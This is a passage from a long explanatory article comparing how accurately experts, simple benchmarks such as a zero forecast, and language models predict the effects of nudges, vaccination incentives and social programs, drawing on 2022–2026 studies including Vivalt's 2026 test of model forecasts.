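The zero forecast is a harder test for scientists than a comparison with non-experts. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) rescored the predictions of 640 behavioral scientists from five earlier studies. Three of these studies covered nudges. One was a megastudy (a single large trial of many treatments) of 53 ways to get a gym chain's customers to exercise more. Another tested 22 sets of text messages encouraging Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine. The third used the nudge unit trials that DellaVigna and Linos collected.

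| Outcome | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result | Scientists' squared error | Zero forecast's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week | 90 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people | 24 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.2 | 4.8 |
| Extra take-up in nudge unit trials (percentage points) | 237 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 54.6 | 7.5 |

In all three studies, a forecast of no effect was much more accurate than the scientists' forecasts. The overestimate was most extreme in the gym study, where practitioners expected the average nudge to add two and a half visits a week and it added about one every six weeks. That result calls for some caution, because so wide a gap could also arise if some forecasters gave total visits rather than the increase. The overestimates in the other two studies, by factors of about two and three, are closer to what DellaVigna and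 Vivalt found.

Experience running nudge trials may make forecasts slightly more accurate. Forecasters who had run more than five trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 for those who had run none, but the difference could be due to chance.

Bowen also rescored a version of the experiment by DellaVigna and Pope. The economists saw the results for no payment, a low payment and a high payment, and predicted the other 15 conditions. Bowen applied a simple rule, drawing straight lines between the three known results and assuming that people respond only to the money they expect to earn. The rule's squared error was almost identical to the economists'. The economists gave too much weight to psychology. For example, they expected a two-week delay in payment to lower the average score by 71 points from a base of about 2,000, but the delay lowered it by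 only 25.

DellaVigna and Pope found that experts predicted the same kind of task quite well, but that finding describes the average of all the experts' forecasts, which was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. Bowen's scores are for individual scientists, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### What averaging removes

Each person's forecast error has two parts. One is the error that all the forecasters share, such as a general belief that nudges work well. The other is the person's own deviation from the group, which is as likely to be too low as too high. When many people forecast the same effect independently, their deviations tend to cancel, but the shared error stays:

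expected squared error of the average = (shared error)² + (spread of individual forecasts)² ÷ (number of forecasters)

Suppose a program's true effect is 0.06 SD and forecasters predict 0.16 SD on average, with a spread of 0.20 SD. Their shared error is 0.10 SD, so a single forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.050. Averaging ten forecasters reduces this to 0.014. Averaging 79 reduces it to 0.0105; 79 is the median number of forecasts per completed project on the prediction platform, according to a World Bank blog. Adding more forecasters can't reduce it below 0.010, the square of the shared error. A forecast of zero effect has a squared error of 0.06² = 0.0036.

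By the same formula, the squared error of the scientists' average forecast in Bowen's nudge studies is at least the square of their average overestimate. In the gym study, they overestimated by 2.32 visits on average, so the minimum is 5.4, and averaging could have removed at most about a tenth of the squared error of 6.02. In the flu study, the average overestimate was 2.41 people per 100, so the minimum is 5.8. Averaging might have removed up to nine tenths of the squared error of 64.2 there, because the scientists disagreed so widely. In the nudge unit trials, the minimum is 11.4.

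All three minimums are higher than the squared error of the zero forecast. The gap is very large for the gym study but uncertain for the other two, because their average overestimates have wide margins of error.

GoodUI, a website that collects tests of web page designs, reports the same pattern in its *Experiment Estimation Study*. The typical person's guess was off by about 2.7 percentage points. Larger crowds were more precise, but their average guess was about 0.8 points too high at every crowd size.

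Similarly, averaging many answers from one AI model removes the random variation between them but not any optimism they share.

### Forecasts after a failed pilot

Ahrenshop and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether a discouraging pilot study lowers expectations, as it ought to, with 280 academics and policy researchers. In the trial, provincial politicians in Pakistan recorded messages and questions for their constituents, and an automated system delivered them to voters by phone. Neither the pilot nor the full trial found that the calls changed what voters thought of their politician or the government.

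The forecasters' average predictions were often more than five times the measured effects. This ratio exaggerates the error, because almost any positive forecast is many times an effect close to zero. Even forecasters who knew that the pilot had found no effect made predictions that were too high.

The forecasters also predicted how many people would respond to the calls. Among forecasters who said they were unfamiliar with research on such technology, those who had seen the pilot's results expected the share of voters answering the politician's question to be 16 percentage points lower than those who had not. Seeing the results made almost no difference to the predictions of forecasters who said they were familiar with the research.

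Some of this stubbornness may be reasonable, because an expert could assume that researchers who went ahead after a failed pilot had improved the program first. A single trial that found no effect also can't show how well experts would forecast the effects of a program that works. But the result fits the evidence from the prediction platform, where expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy either.

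### Why people expect too much

Bowen suggests that forecasters concentrate on the treatment and forget everything else that affects behavior. Someone who reads about a message praising gym members for their "grit" may not think about the members' work schedules, their health or the weather, which also affect how often they exercise.

Publication bias is another possible cause. Ahrenshop and colleagues doubt that it explains their result, because about half of published economics trials report no significant effect and the forecasters would have seen many of them. But people who know this may still base their idea of a typical effect on the trials that do find one. In the nudge unit study, the average forecast of 5.0 percentage points was between the 8.7 points in academic journals and the 1.4 points in the units' complete record. We would expect this if forecasters discounted the published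 results too little.

Overoptimism about nudges can weaken support for better policies. Bowen cites an experiment in which policymakers were less willing to back a carbon tax when a nudge was also available. Accurate information about how little the nudge would do shifted support back toward the tax.

### What policymakers expect

Policymakers are even more optimistic than researchers. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people, most of them at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly government program staff and technical advisers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. In one task, respondents predicted how much a cash transfer program would raise school enrollment from a base of 90%. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects, which showed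 both what they expected and how sure they were.

The policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers and were more confident in their predictions, although they said they knew less about such programs. Their higher expectations were not clearly wrong. Vivalt and Coville compared them with 36 earlier estimates for programs that pay families if they meet conditions such as sending their children to school. Among the estimates between 0 and 10 percentage points, the average was 4.4, and the policymakers' expectations had a similar distribution. This comparison leaves out any negative estimates, and publication bias may have inflated the others, so it doesn't prove the policymakers right, but it is a reason not to assume that the more cautious group is more accurate.

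Vivalt and Coville then showed respondents invented results from further studies of the program. One result was randomly set two percentage points above or below what the person had expected. People changed their expectations more after good news than after bad news. They also paid too little attention to how precise the results were, so they gave too much weight to weak studies. Together, the two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified and to give a 95% range that was 31% too narrow.

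The biases didn't differ significantly between the groups. Vivalt and Coville suggest that policymakers may start with higher expectations because they have seen different evidence, not because they reason differently about it. People took better account of a study's precision when they saw the number of participants instead of a confidence interval.

### Bets on replication

People also forecast whether published findings will replicate. In a prediction market, researchers trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the contract's price serves as the group's estimate of the probability that it will. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled data from four projects that ran such markets and surveys alongside large replication efforts in psychology and economics. According to *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022),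 the forecasts in these projects were right in 58% to 86% of cases. The markets averaged 73% and the surveys 66%.

That is better than chance, but chance is a weak benchmark. In the psychology project, Bowen puts the probability that an average study would replicate at 32%, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about 68% of the time. The surveyed psychologists put the average probability at 54%, so they were too optimistic about their own field. A forecast of 50% for every study would have scored better than theirs.

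Researchers can often tell reliable findings from unreliable ones, even when they overestimate how many are reliable. This skill can help an official choose which published programs to trust, but not estimate how large an effect to expect.

### Forecasts of social trends

Forecasting the benefit of a sweeping reform also requires predicting how society would change without it. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested this skill in two tournaments during the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams of social scientists received several years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, and predicted the following months. The first tournament had 86 teams and covered a year. The second had 120 teams and covered the last six months of that year.

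On average, the scientists were no more accurate than three simple statistical models. One model repeated the historical average, one continued a straight-line trend, and one let the latest value drift at random. In the first tournament, the scientists were also no more accurate on average than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public, and they significantly beat all three models on only one of the 12 measures. In the second, with more recent data, they beat all three significantly on five measures, but their forecasts of polarization had about twice the error of the straight-line trend.

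These forecasts concern trends, not treatment effects, so they can't show whether the scientists would overestimate the benefits of a reform. Teams that had studied the subject were more accurate, whereas expertise didn't help in the forecasts of treatment effects. Teams that used past data and simpler models were also more accurate.

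## AI forecasts from simulated participants

A language model can forecast a program's effect by giving its opinion, as a person would. Many researchers instead have the model play the participants in a study, one at a time, and then analyze these simulated participants' answers as if they came from a real experiment.

### From a profile to a treatment effect

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) illustrates the method with an online shop's test of a new banner. The model first receives a customer profile, such as a 35-year-old electronics enthusiast who shops often. It then reads the study material, which is the current banner (free shipping on orders of $25 or more) for the control group and the new banner (20% off for members) for the treatment group. Finally, it answers the outcome question of whether this customer would click.

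The researchers repeat these steps with many profiles, average the answers in each group and take the difference, without asking the model to estimate the effect directly. If 6% of the simulated customers click on the new banner and 5% on the old one, the forecast effect is one percentage point.

A language model chooses each word according to probabilities, so some researchers use its probability of answering "yes" instead of its actual answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30, "no" has 0.20 and other words share the rest, the simulated customer has a 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.20) = 60% chance of clicking.

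Hut and Masoero distinguish two sources of error. The first is chance, because researchers simulate only some of the people in a study. If about half of the participants say yes, simulating 1,000 people in each group gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and simulating 100,000 gives 0.2. The second is the gap between how the model answers and how people behave. Averaging more answers does not reduce this gap, just as averaging more human forecasts does not reduce the error the forecasters share.

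The method is better suited to interventions that fit into a prompt, such as a banner, than to ones like a year of tutoring. Simulated participants also usually respond independently of one another, so a simulation of the French job counseling program would have missed the jobs that counseled people took from other job seekers. The tests described below all concern light interventions, such as brief messages and small payments.

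### Survey experiments

In a *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 70 American survey experiments. All 70 were preregistered and used nationally representative samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects in total. The researchers used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to simulate the participants.

GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet published or online when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization of the results can't explain it.

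But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study for The Conversation, says it did so by a factor of about two. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones gave more accurate results than using either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat better for white and Republican samples than for others.

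*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint of the same study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. It also reported that multiplying every forecast by 0.56, so that 10 percentage points became 5.6, cut the typical error from 10.9 to 5.3 percentage points.

The preprint had 476 effects and 105,165 participants, and the data changed slightly before publication. The overestimate stayed about the same, since a factor of 0.56 means the forecasts were about 1.8 times too large (1 ÷ 0.56). Human forecasters overestimate by a similar amount, and Vivalt advises shrinking their predictions by about half.

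Even if GPT-4 had ranked the effects perfectly, overestimating each by a factor of 1.8 would have made its squared error 0.8² = 64% of the squared error from forecasting zero for every effect. Any ranking mistakes would have brought the two errors closer together.

These errors concern the size of effects in either direction. A survey experiment may compare two descriptions of the same policy, and a model that exaggerates the difference between them hasn't necessarily exaggerated anyone's benefit. A model that doubles every effect would double the benefit of a helpful program and the harm of a harmful one.

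Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower than for the survey experiments but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. In the preprint, correlations were much lower for field experiments, which observe people in everyday settings, than for surveys.

Part of this drop may be simple arithmetic. Imagine that each forecast equals the true effect plus a random error of about 5 percentage points. If the true effects have a spread of 10 points, the correlation between forecasts and effects is

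10 ÷ √(10² + 5²) ≈ 0.89

If all the treatments do about equally well, and their effects have a spread of only 2 points, the same errors give

2 ÷ √(2² + 5²) ≈ 0.37

A high correlation across very different survey experiments is weak evidence that a model can compare similar programs, such as picking the best of ten tutoring programs.

GPT-4 is also an old model by 2026 standards. Newer models may exaggerate more or less than it does, so anyone who simulates participants with one would have to estimate a new correction factor.

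### Agreement with published psychology

In *Can AI replace human subjects?*, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 psychology experiments from leading social science journals. The experiments had 618 main effects and 138 interactions. A main effect is the overall difference a treatment makes. An interaction means that this difference depends on something else, such as age, if a message persuades young people more than old people.

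GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, and it distorted effect sizes, according to a summary in *The AI interviewer*. The weaker result on interactions matters to officials who want to know which people a program would help most.

The 76% is hard to interpret because it measures agreement with published results, which may be wrong. In large replication projects covering other experiments, only 36% to 62% of published results held up. If the experiments that Cui and colleagues chose are about as reliable, GPT-4 agreed with the original papers more often than new human participants would have. Some of its successes would then be forecasts of effects that don't exist. For this reason, the preregistered surveys in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues are a better test.

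### Clicks on marketing banners

Hut and Masoero checked simulations against 67 past marketing comparisons at a large e-commerce service. The service had randomly shown customers different versions of a banner or similar material and counted their clicks, so the results measure behavior rather than survey answers. An off-the-shelf general-purpose model played 1,000 customers in each simulation. Each simulated customer had the profile of a real one from the original test and saw both versions.

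The simulations got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the forecast effects were far too large, and the average error was several times the median real effect.

Hut and Masoero also checked whether the simulations would have led to the right decisions. They classed each real and simulated result as positive, negative or inconclusive, based on the estimated probability that the new version was better. The real results were split about evenly among the three classes. Because the simulated effects were so large, their probabilities were too often close to 0 or 1, and small or doubtful differences looked like clear wins or losses. The simulated and real classes matched in only 41% of cases, compared with 33% for random choice.

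In 16 of the tests, Hut and Masoero corrected the simulated click rates using the same customers' earlier behavior, and the squared error fell by a factor of about 77. Most of the real effects were small, so shrinking the forecasts toward zero could achieve much of this improvement by itself.

### Two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to two trials much closer to social policy. Both tested ways to persuade people to get vaccinated against COVID-19 and used official records to check who did.

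The Swedish trial randomly assigned 8,286 adults aged 18 to 49 to a control group or one of five treatments. One treatment paid people 200 kronor (about $24) to get vaccinated. Three were nudges: an information quiz, a task about arguments for vaccination and a prompt about its social impact. The fifth group received no reminders. In the Ghanaian trial, people in rural villages watched one of four 45-second videos. One was a placebo, one carried a health message, and two offered cash for vaccination within six weeks, about $3 in one and $10 in the other.

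Batistoni and colleagues used five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes each of OLMo 2 and Qwen3, which anyone can download. They set aside 60% of each trial's participants and compared the forecasts with the results for those people. The table shows some forecasts from the models as their developers released them.

| Change in vaccination (percentage points) | Swedish payment | Average of three Swedish nudges | $3 offer in Ghana |
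|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 4.7 | 0.5 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 3.3 | −5.5 |
| OLMo 2, smaller | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| OLMo 2, larger | 0.5 | 24.3 | −39.2 |
| Qwen3, smaller | 5.7 | 14.4 | −34.9 |
| Qwen3, larger | 8.4 | 31.7 | 11.2 |

The nudges had almost no effect, but four of the five models forecast average gains of 3 to 32 points. The smaller OLMo 2 model came close only because it predicted that about 2% of people in every Swedish group would get vaccinated, which implied almost no effect.

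All five forecasts underestimated the effect of the cash offer in Ghana, and three models predicted that the money would discourage people. So simulations don't always overestimate benefits, and multiplying a forecast by a factor such as 0.56 can't correct it if it has the wrong sign.

GPT-4o's forecast was nearly right for the Swedish payment, and the larger Qwen3 model's was nearly right for the offer in Ghana. Both models finished training after the trials were published, so their training data may have included the results. But training on a paper doesn't guarantee a correct forecast. OLMo 2's training data includes the Swedish paper, and neither version of the model reproduced its results.

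### Extra training on related studies

Batistoni and colleagues then gave the four downloadable models extra training, known as fine-tuning, on data drawn from 87,680 individual records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. The fine-tuned models estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points, compared with an actual effect of 4.7.

The average of these forecasts is 17 points, over three times the actual effect. Averaging would therefore have removed the models' wide disagreement but left a large overestimate, as it did with the human forecasters in Bowen's nudge studies.

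The models had learned an overall vaccination rate of about 30% from the records, but not how treatments change it. In three of the four models, the wording of the treatment accounted for 61% to 72% of the variation in predictions, but among the real participants it accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in who got vaccinated.

The training records also had poor data on cash payments. They included data on actual behavior for only two payments. One had raised vaccination by one point, and a labeling error made the other look harmful. Better records might have improved the forecasts.

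### Extra training on a pilot

The models did better after training on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's participants. The next table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) across the five Swedish and three Ghanaian effects. The ranges cover the four downloadable models.

| Forecast | Typical error, Sweden (points) | Typical error, Ghana (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Models as released | 2.3–24.7 | 2.0–44.5 |
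| Trained on related studies | 8.0–19.1 | 1.1–22.1 |
| Trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
| Trained on related studies, then the pilot | 1.3–3.3 | 3.8–8.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates, without a model | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Zero forecast | 2.3 | 10.2 |

Training on the pilot removed the most extreme forecasts, but the remaining errors were indistinguishable from those of a zero forecast, which predicts that no treatment will have any effect. In Sweden, the zero forecast did as well as the best model trained on the pilot alone.

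The models may still have learned something, because chance error in the trials means that even a perfect forecast could have missed the measured effects by up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. The Ghanaian results were especially unstable. The $10 offer raised vaccination by 11 points among the participants set aside for testing, but when Batistoni and colleagues added another fifth of the sample, the effect fell to about zero.

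Stronger evidence is that the models' forecasts resemble the result of the Swedish pilot, in which vaccination was 1.6 points higher with the payment than without it. The models trained only on that pilot forecast effects of 1.6 to 2.8 points, well short of 4.7. They had largely copied the pilot's result, including its chance error.

In Ghana, the pilot had only ten or eleven villages in each group, and by chance the $10 offer appeared to reduce vaccination by 6.9 points. The models mostly learned to associate village names with high or low vaccination rates, which was of little use for people who lived elsewhere. The effects they forecast for other villages were much smaller than the pilot's estimates. This made the forecasts more accurate, because a forecast of zero effect was more accurate than the pilot.

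Batistoni and colleagues also compared the trained models with ordinary regressions fitted to the same data. In 72 comparisons, the language model was more accurate once and less accurate 26 times. In the other 45, neither was clearly more accurate.

After pilot training, the Swedish models predicted who would get vaccinated with 15% to 17% less squared error than a forecast that assumed everyone in a group was equally likely to. A regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccines did about as well. However, according to Batistoni and colleagues, a treatment effect of 5 points changes the squared error for individuals by only about 0.002, so a model can predict individuals well and still miss the effect entirely.

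These models are much weaker than the best of 2026, and two vaccination trials are a narrow test. A better model might not predict that offering villagers money would lower vaccination by tens of percentage points. But trials this small and noisy might not show that the better model was more accurate than a forecast of zero effect.

### Why realistic answers are not enough

After pilot training, most simulated vaccination rates were within chance error of the real ones, so the simulations looked convincing. Researchers often judge a simulation by this kind of resemblance because they can check it before a trial. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that there is little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about human behavior.

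An invented example shows how resemblance can mislead. A message raises support for a policy from 50% to 52%.

| | Support without the message | Support with the message | Average error in support (points) | Forecast effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50% | 52% | – | 2 |
| Simulation A | 45% | 47% | 5 | 2 |
| Simulation B | 49% | 55% | 2 | 6 |

Simulation B is closer to the real answers in both groups, but its forecast effect is three times too large. Simulation A's error is the same in both groups, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's result from the other's.

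*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether this happens in practice, using data from an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experiment compared 11 ways of changing people's beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies and behavior. Li and Ji had three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) answer as each participant. For comparison, they also used two regression methods that learn from human data.

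On a 100-point scale, the models' answers differed from the real participants' by an average of 24 to 26 points, not much worse than the regressions' 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with only about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, how closely the models matched participants' answers had a correlation of just 0.10 with how accurately they estimated the effects. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

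Choosing a prompt by its realism made the forecasts worse. Li and Ji compared prompts using only the control group, as a researcher would have to do before a trial. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included examples from similar real people, but it increased the error in the treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, Claude 3 Haiku's error for behavior rose from 8 to 44 points. Another prompt, which told the model to reason from a person's values and beliefs to their actions, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations. Its effect on realism was mixed, so a researcher who looked only at realism could easily have rejected it.

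The errors were largest for behavior. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action (0.11). The correlation was 0.39 in the basic simulations and 0.75 in those with the prompt about values and beliefs.

Li and Ji also reversed the persuasive content of three of the interventions. The forecast effects on beliefs and policy support generally fell, as they should have, but those on action showed no consistent pattern. The models seem to have inferred behavior partly from attitudes, and forecasts made this way can overstate a program's effect on behavior when it has changed only attitudes.

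## AI forecasts asked for directly

A researcher can also ask a model to forecast the treatment effect directly, without simulating participants. In November 2026, Vivalt published the main test of this approach, which compared six models' forecasts with results that other researchers had released earlier that year.

### From a study plan to a scored forecast

Many economists preregister their trials. The registration describes the intervention, the participants and the outcomes, and some researchers attach a pre-analysis plan that sets out the calculations they will do. Vivalt took these documents from two public registries, run by the American Economic Association and the Center for Open Science, and looked for studies whose first results appeared in 2026. Of 100 candidates, 39 had suitable dates and plans that were detailed enough.

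Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 drafted questions from the plans, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked them for duplicates and unclear units. Neither model saw the papers with the results. The questions covered main outcomes, subgroups and different follow-up dates. Most couldn't be scored, usually because the paper reported no matching number.

| Stage | Questions | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted from the plans | 14,103 | 39 |
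| Matched to a reported result | 5,307 | 39 |
| Convertible to SD units | 3,171 | 39 |
| About a treatment effect | 3,068 | 39 |
| Passed the final checks | 1,459 | 36 |

The final checks tested whether each result answered its question. A question about test scores after one year, for example, shouldn't be matched with a result from after two years. Each pair of question and result needed a match score of at least 60 out of 100, and Vivalt dropped the pair if either of two further reviews found that the result answered a different question. The reviewers didn't see the forecasts, so they couldn't favor pairs that made a model look accurate.

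The models answered without web search or other tools. They gave an average forecast and a range, mostly in natural units such as percentage points, which Vivalt converted to SD units. Vivalt calculated the mean squared error by averaging within each paper and then across papers, so a paper with one question counts as much as the one with 319.

### Keeping the results out

A model isn't forecasting a trial's results if they were in its training data. Vivalt therefore tested each model only on papers that came out after its knowledge cutoff, the date its developer publishes for roughly when the model's knowledge ends.

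A study's results can become public before the paper does. Vivalt found early results in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and a program report, and excluded every paper with a possible disclosure. Vivalt also asked the models whether they recalled any results. The answer was no for all 39 papers but yes for some of the excluded ones, so the question could detect at least some leaks.

GPT-5.1's results are further evidence against leakage. Its knowledge cutoff is September 2024, 15 months before the earliest results in the sample, yet its squared error on the full sample was less than half that of the zero forecast.

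Some plans contained other helpful information. The plan for the trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo included figures on how much students had used it, which Vivalt removed. Other plans reported results from pilot studies, and three papers with such plans supplied 611 of the 862 questions that Astra answered. Without those three papers, Astra's squared error was 0.023, compared with 0.044 for the zero forecast, so the pilot results don't explain its advantage.

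### How large the errors were

The table shows the mean squared error of each model, the zero forecast, and a second benchmark that predicts the average effect in the other papers from the same period.

| Forecast | Knowledge cutoff | Since January (36 papers) | Since February (32 papers) | Since May (21 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0398 | 0.0397 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0327 | 0.0332 | 0.0226 |
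| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0323 | 0.0328 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | – | 0.0323 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | – | 0.0323 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | – | – | 0.0213 |
| Other papers' average | – | 0.0745 | 0.0465 | 0.0348 |
| Zero forecast | – | 0.0856 | 0.0541 | 0.0400 |

Every model beat both benchmarks in every period. Astra's squared error was 47% lower than the zero forecast's. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract the trials' chance error, its error was 62% lower (0.0145 against 0.0383). More capable models tended to be more accurate, but the only large gap was between GPT-5.1 and the rest.

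Astra's median error was 0.053 SD and its average error was 0.098 SD. The average is higher because Astra's forecasts were far off for a few papers. These errors are small compared with the full range of effects in economics, but not compared with the effect of a typical school program, which averaged 0.06 SD in the large British and American trials. If a forecast of 0.06 SD is off by 0.053 SD, the program's actual effect could be almost zero or nearly twice the forecast.

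The two benchmarks also give a rough idea of the average effect. The gap between their squared errors is roughly the square of that average, so the average effect since May was about

√(0.0400 − 0.0348) ≈ 0.07 SD

Knowing this average removes 0.0052 of the zero forecast's error. Astra removed another 0.0135 by predicting different effects for different treatments and outcomes. Some of these differences are easy to predict. In one study, Brazilians received free newspaper subscriptions before an election, which would predictably change what they read more than how they voted.

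The models also recognized some very effective programs. Four papers are in the January sample but not the February one, so their errors can be worked out from the difference between the two columns. For the zero forecast, the mean squared error on those four papers was

(36 × 0.0856 − 32 × 0.0541) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.34

The typical effect was therefore about √0.34 ≈ 0.58 SD, far above the usual range. The same calculation gives a typical error of only 0.17 SD for GPT-5.5 and about 0.20 SD for GPT-5.1. One of the four papers is a trial of supervised Khan Academy practice in Indian schools, and its title includes the phrase "massive learning gains." A forecaster who predicted the average of 0.06 SD for every school program would have missed those gains.

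### Against a meta-analysis

Predicting zero or a general average ignores what researchers know about a specific type of program. Vivalt therefore returned to the older collection of development evaluations and tested how well a meta-analysis of other studies with the same program type and outcome would have predicted each study's result. The median error was 0.093 SD, and the mean squared error was 0.095, more than four times Astra's.

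This comparison favors the models, because effects in the older studies were larger, which left more room for error. After Vivalt rescaled the older effects to match the size of effects since May, the meta-analysis had a squared error of 0.035. Astra's 0.021 is still lower, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

A meta-analysis could do better if it accounted for who ran each program, where and for whom. Vivalt calculates that such details would have to explain at least 40% of the variation between studies to match Astra, even after the rescaling. In the older data, the single most useful detail typically explained about 10%, so the models may be combining several details, as a good human forecaster would.

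### Different prompts and repeated questions

Asking the same model again changes its forecasts little. In a check on 339 questions, two sets of forecasts by Astra differed by an average of 0.009 SD and had a correlation of 0.99, so averaging many answers from Astra would remove very little of its error.

Vivalt also tried five other prompts, such as asking the model to act as an independent expert, or to consider results from similar studies or several possible scenarios. None of the five improved accuracy consistently across models. Giving the models less time to reason made no statistically significant difference.

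Forecasts tended to be more accurate for studies with longer plans. An official who asks about "a national tutoring program" in one sentence gives a model much less information, and may get a worse forecast than these results suggest. Researchers may also write longer plans for studies that are easier to predict, which could explain part of the pattern.

### What beating zero means for the iron law

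These results are evidence against treating the iron law as advice to start from a forecast of zero. Even using one general average as the forecast for every study was more accurate than forecasting zero, and the models' separate forecasts were more accurate still.

These results are consistent with the looser claim that most evaluations find no significant effect, because a model can beat the zero forecast by identifying the few programs that work. The sample contains too few large programs to show whether their average effect is zero.

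### Do the forecasts run too high?

A model's forecasts can be more accurate than the zero forecast and still exaggerate. Vivalt fitted lines to the forecasts and results since May and found slopes of 0.86 for Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Fable 5 and 0.86 for Astra. If these are calibration slopes, two programs whose Astra forecasts differ by 0.10 SD have actual effects that differ by about 0.086 SD on average, so the exaggeration is mild. For GPT-4's simulated participants, the best correction was to multiply every forecast by 0.56.

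Vivalt's text doesn't specify whether the line predicts results from forecasts, as a calibration slope requires, or forecasts from results. The first is more likely, because the accompanying chart groups the forecasts by size and shows the average result in each group. The difference matters. Suppose the line runs the other way, passes through zero and gives each paper equal weight. The average product of forecast and result would then be 0.86 × 0.0400 = 0.0344, and the calibration slope would be

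0.0344 ÷ (0.0213 − 0.0400 + 2 × 0.0344) ≈ 0.69

Here the denominator is the average squared forecast. A slope of 0.69 would mean more exaggeration, though still less than in the simulations. We can't credit the improvement to direct questions alone, because Vivalt also used much newer models and a different set of studies.

The slope is weak evidence about social programs in particular. If every question counts equally in the fitted line, two papers supply 594 of the 862 points. One is the Brazilian newspaper study. The other tested whether American nursing homes respond differently to applicants of different races, and did not evaluate a program. Both papers' plans included pilot results.

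Forecasts with a good slope can also be too high on average, and Vivalt doesn't report the mean bias. It can't be larger than the average error of 0.098 SD, but that limit is too loose to be very useful because it exceeds the average effect of a school program.

The forecast ranges are more reassuring, since the 80% intervals from five of the six models contained 75% to 83% of the results. The models also gave wider intervals for effects that proved harder to predict, so the width of an interval helps show how far to trust a forecast.

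Good coverage rules out a large general bias but not a modest one. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.15 SD, its intervals have the right width for that spread, and all its forecasts are 0.045 SD too high. About 78% of results would still fall inside the 80% intervals. The bias would appear only in the imbalance between the misses, with 16% of results below the interval and 6% above it.

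Publication bias may also make the models look less optimistic than they are. If researchers are slower to release disappointing results, a model that overestimates the benefits of programs in general would look more accurate in this sample.

### Few of the studies are large programs

Judging by their titles, only about four of the 36 papers concern interventions on a large scale:

- bans on phones in American schools, which lock students' phones in pouches
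- limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits
- a large-scale program to teach children basic skills
- a nationwide program that rewards electricity customers for using less at peak times

These papers supply 127 of the 1,459 questions. Only the sugary drinks and electricity papers, which supply 15 questions between them, came out late enough to test Astra. Much of the remaining sample is survey experiments and trials of messages, small incentives and AI tools.

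The phone bans and the drink limits are already in force, so they come closest to the policies an official might ask about. Both studies compared changes in places with and without the policy but did not assign the policy at random, so a gap between forecast and result could come from an error in the study as well as in the forecast.

Vivalt plots the error for each paper but gives no separate figures for these two policies. Those for the drink limits can be roughly calculated from the published tables, because Vivalt also reports the results without the drink-limits paper, whose plan contained invented example numbers. After allowing for rounding, Astra's typical error for the limits was at most about 0.14 SD, and the typical effect was at most about 0.11 SD. The limits had fairly small effects on the outcomes in the study, but these figures don't establish whether Astra did better than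 a forecast of zero. The phone ban study came out before Astra's test period, so only the older models forecast it.

The Agency Fund's *Forecast the results of social science RCTs* announces a stricter test, a competition to predict randomized trials that have no results yet. It is due to open in December 2026, and entrants will submit forecasts by March 2027. The organizers will drop any trial whose results are shared before then, and they plan to score forecasts for the rest during 2027 on accuracy and stated uncertainty. Excluding trials with known results removes most of the risk of leakage, but the competition will again cover only interventions that someone can randomize.

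### Getting the direction right

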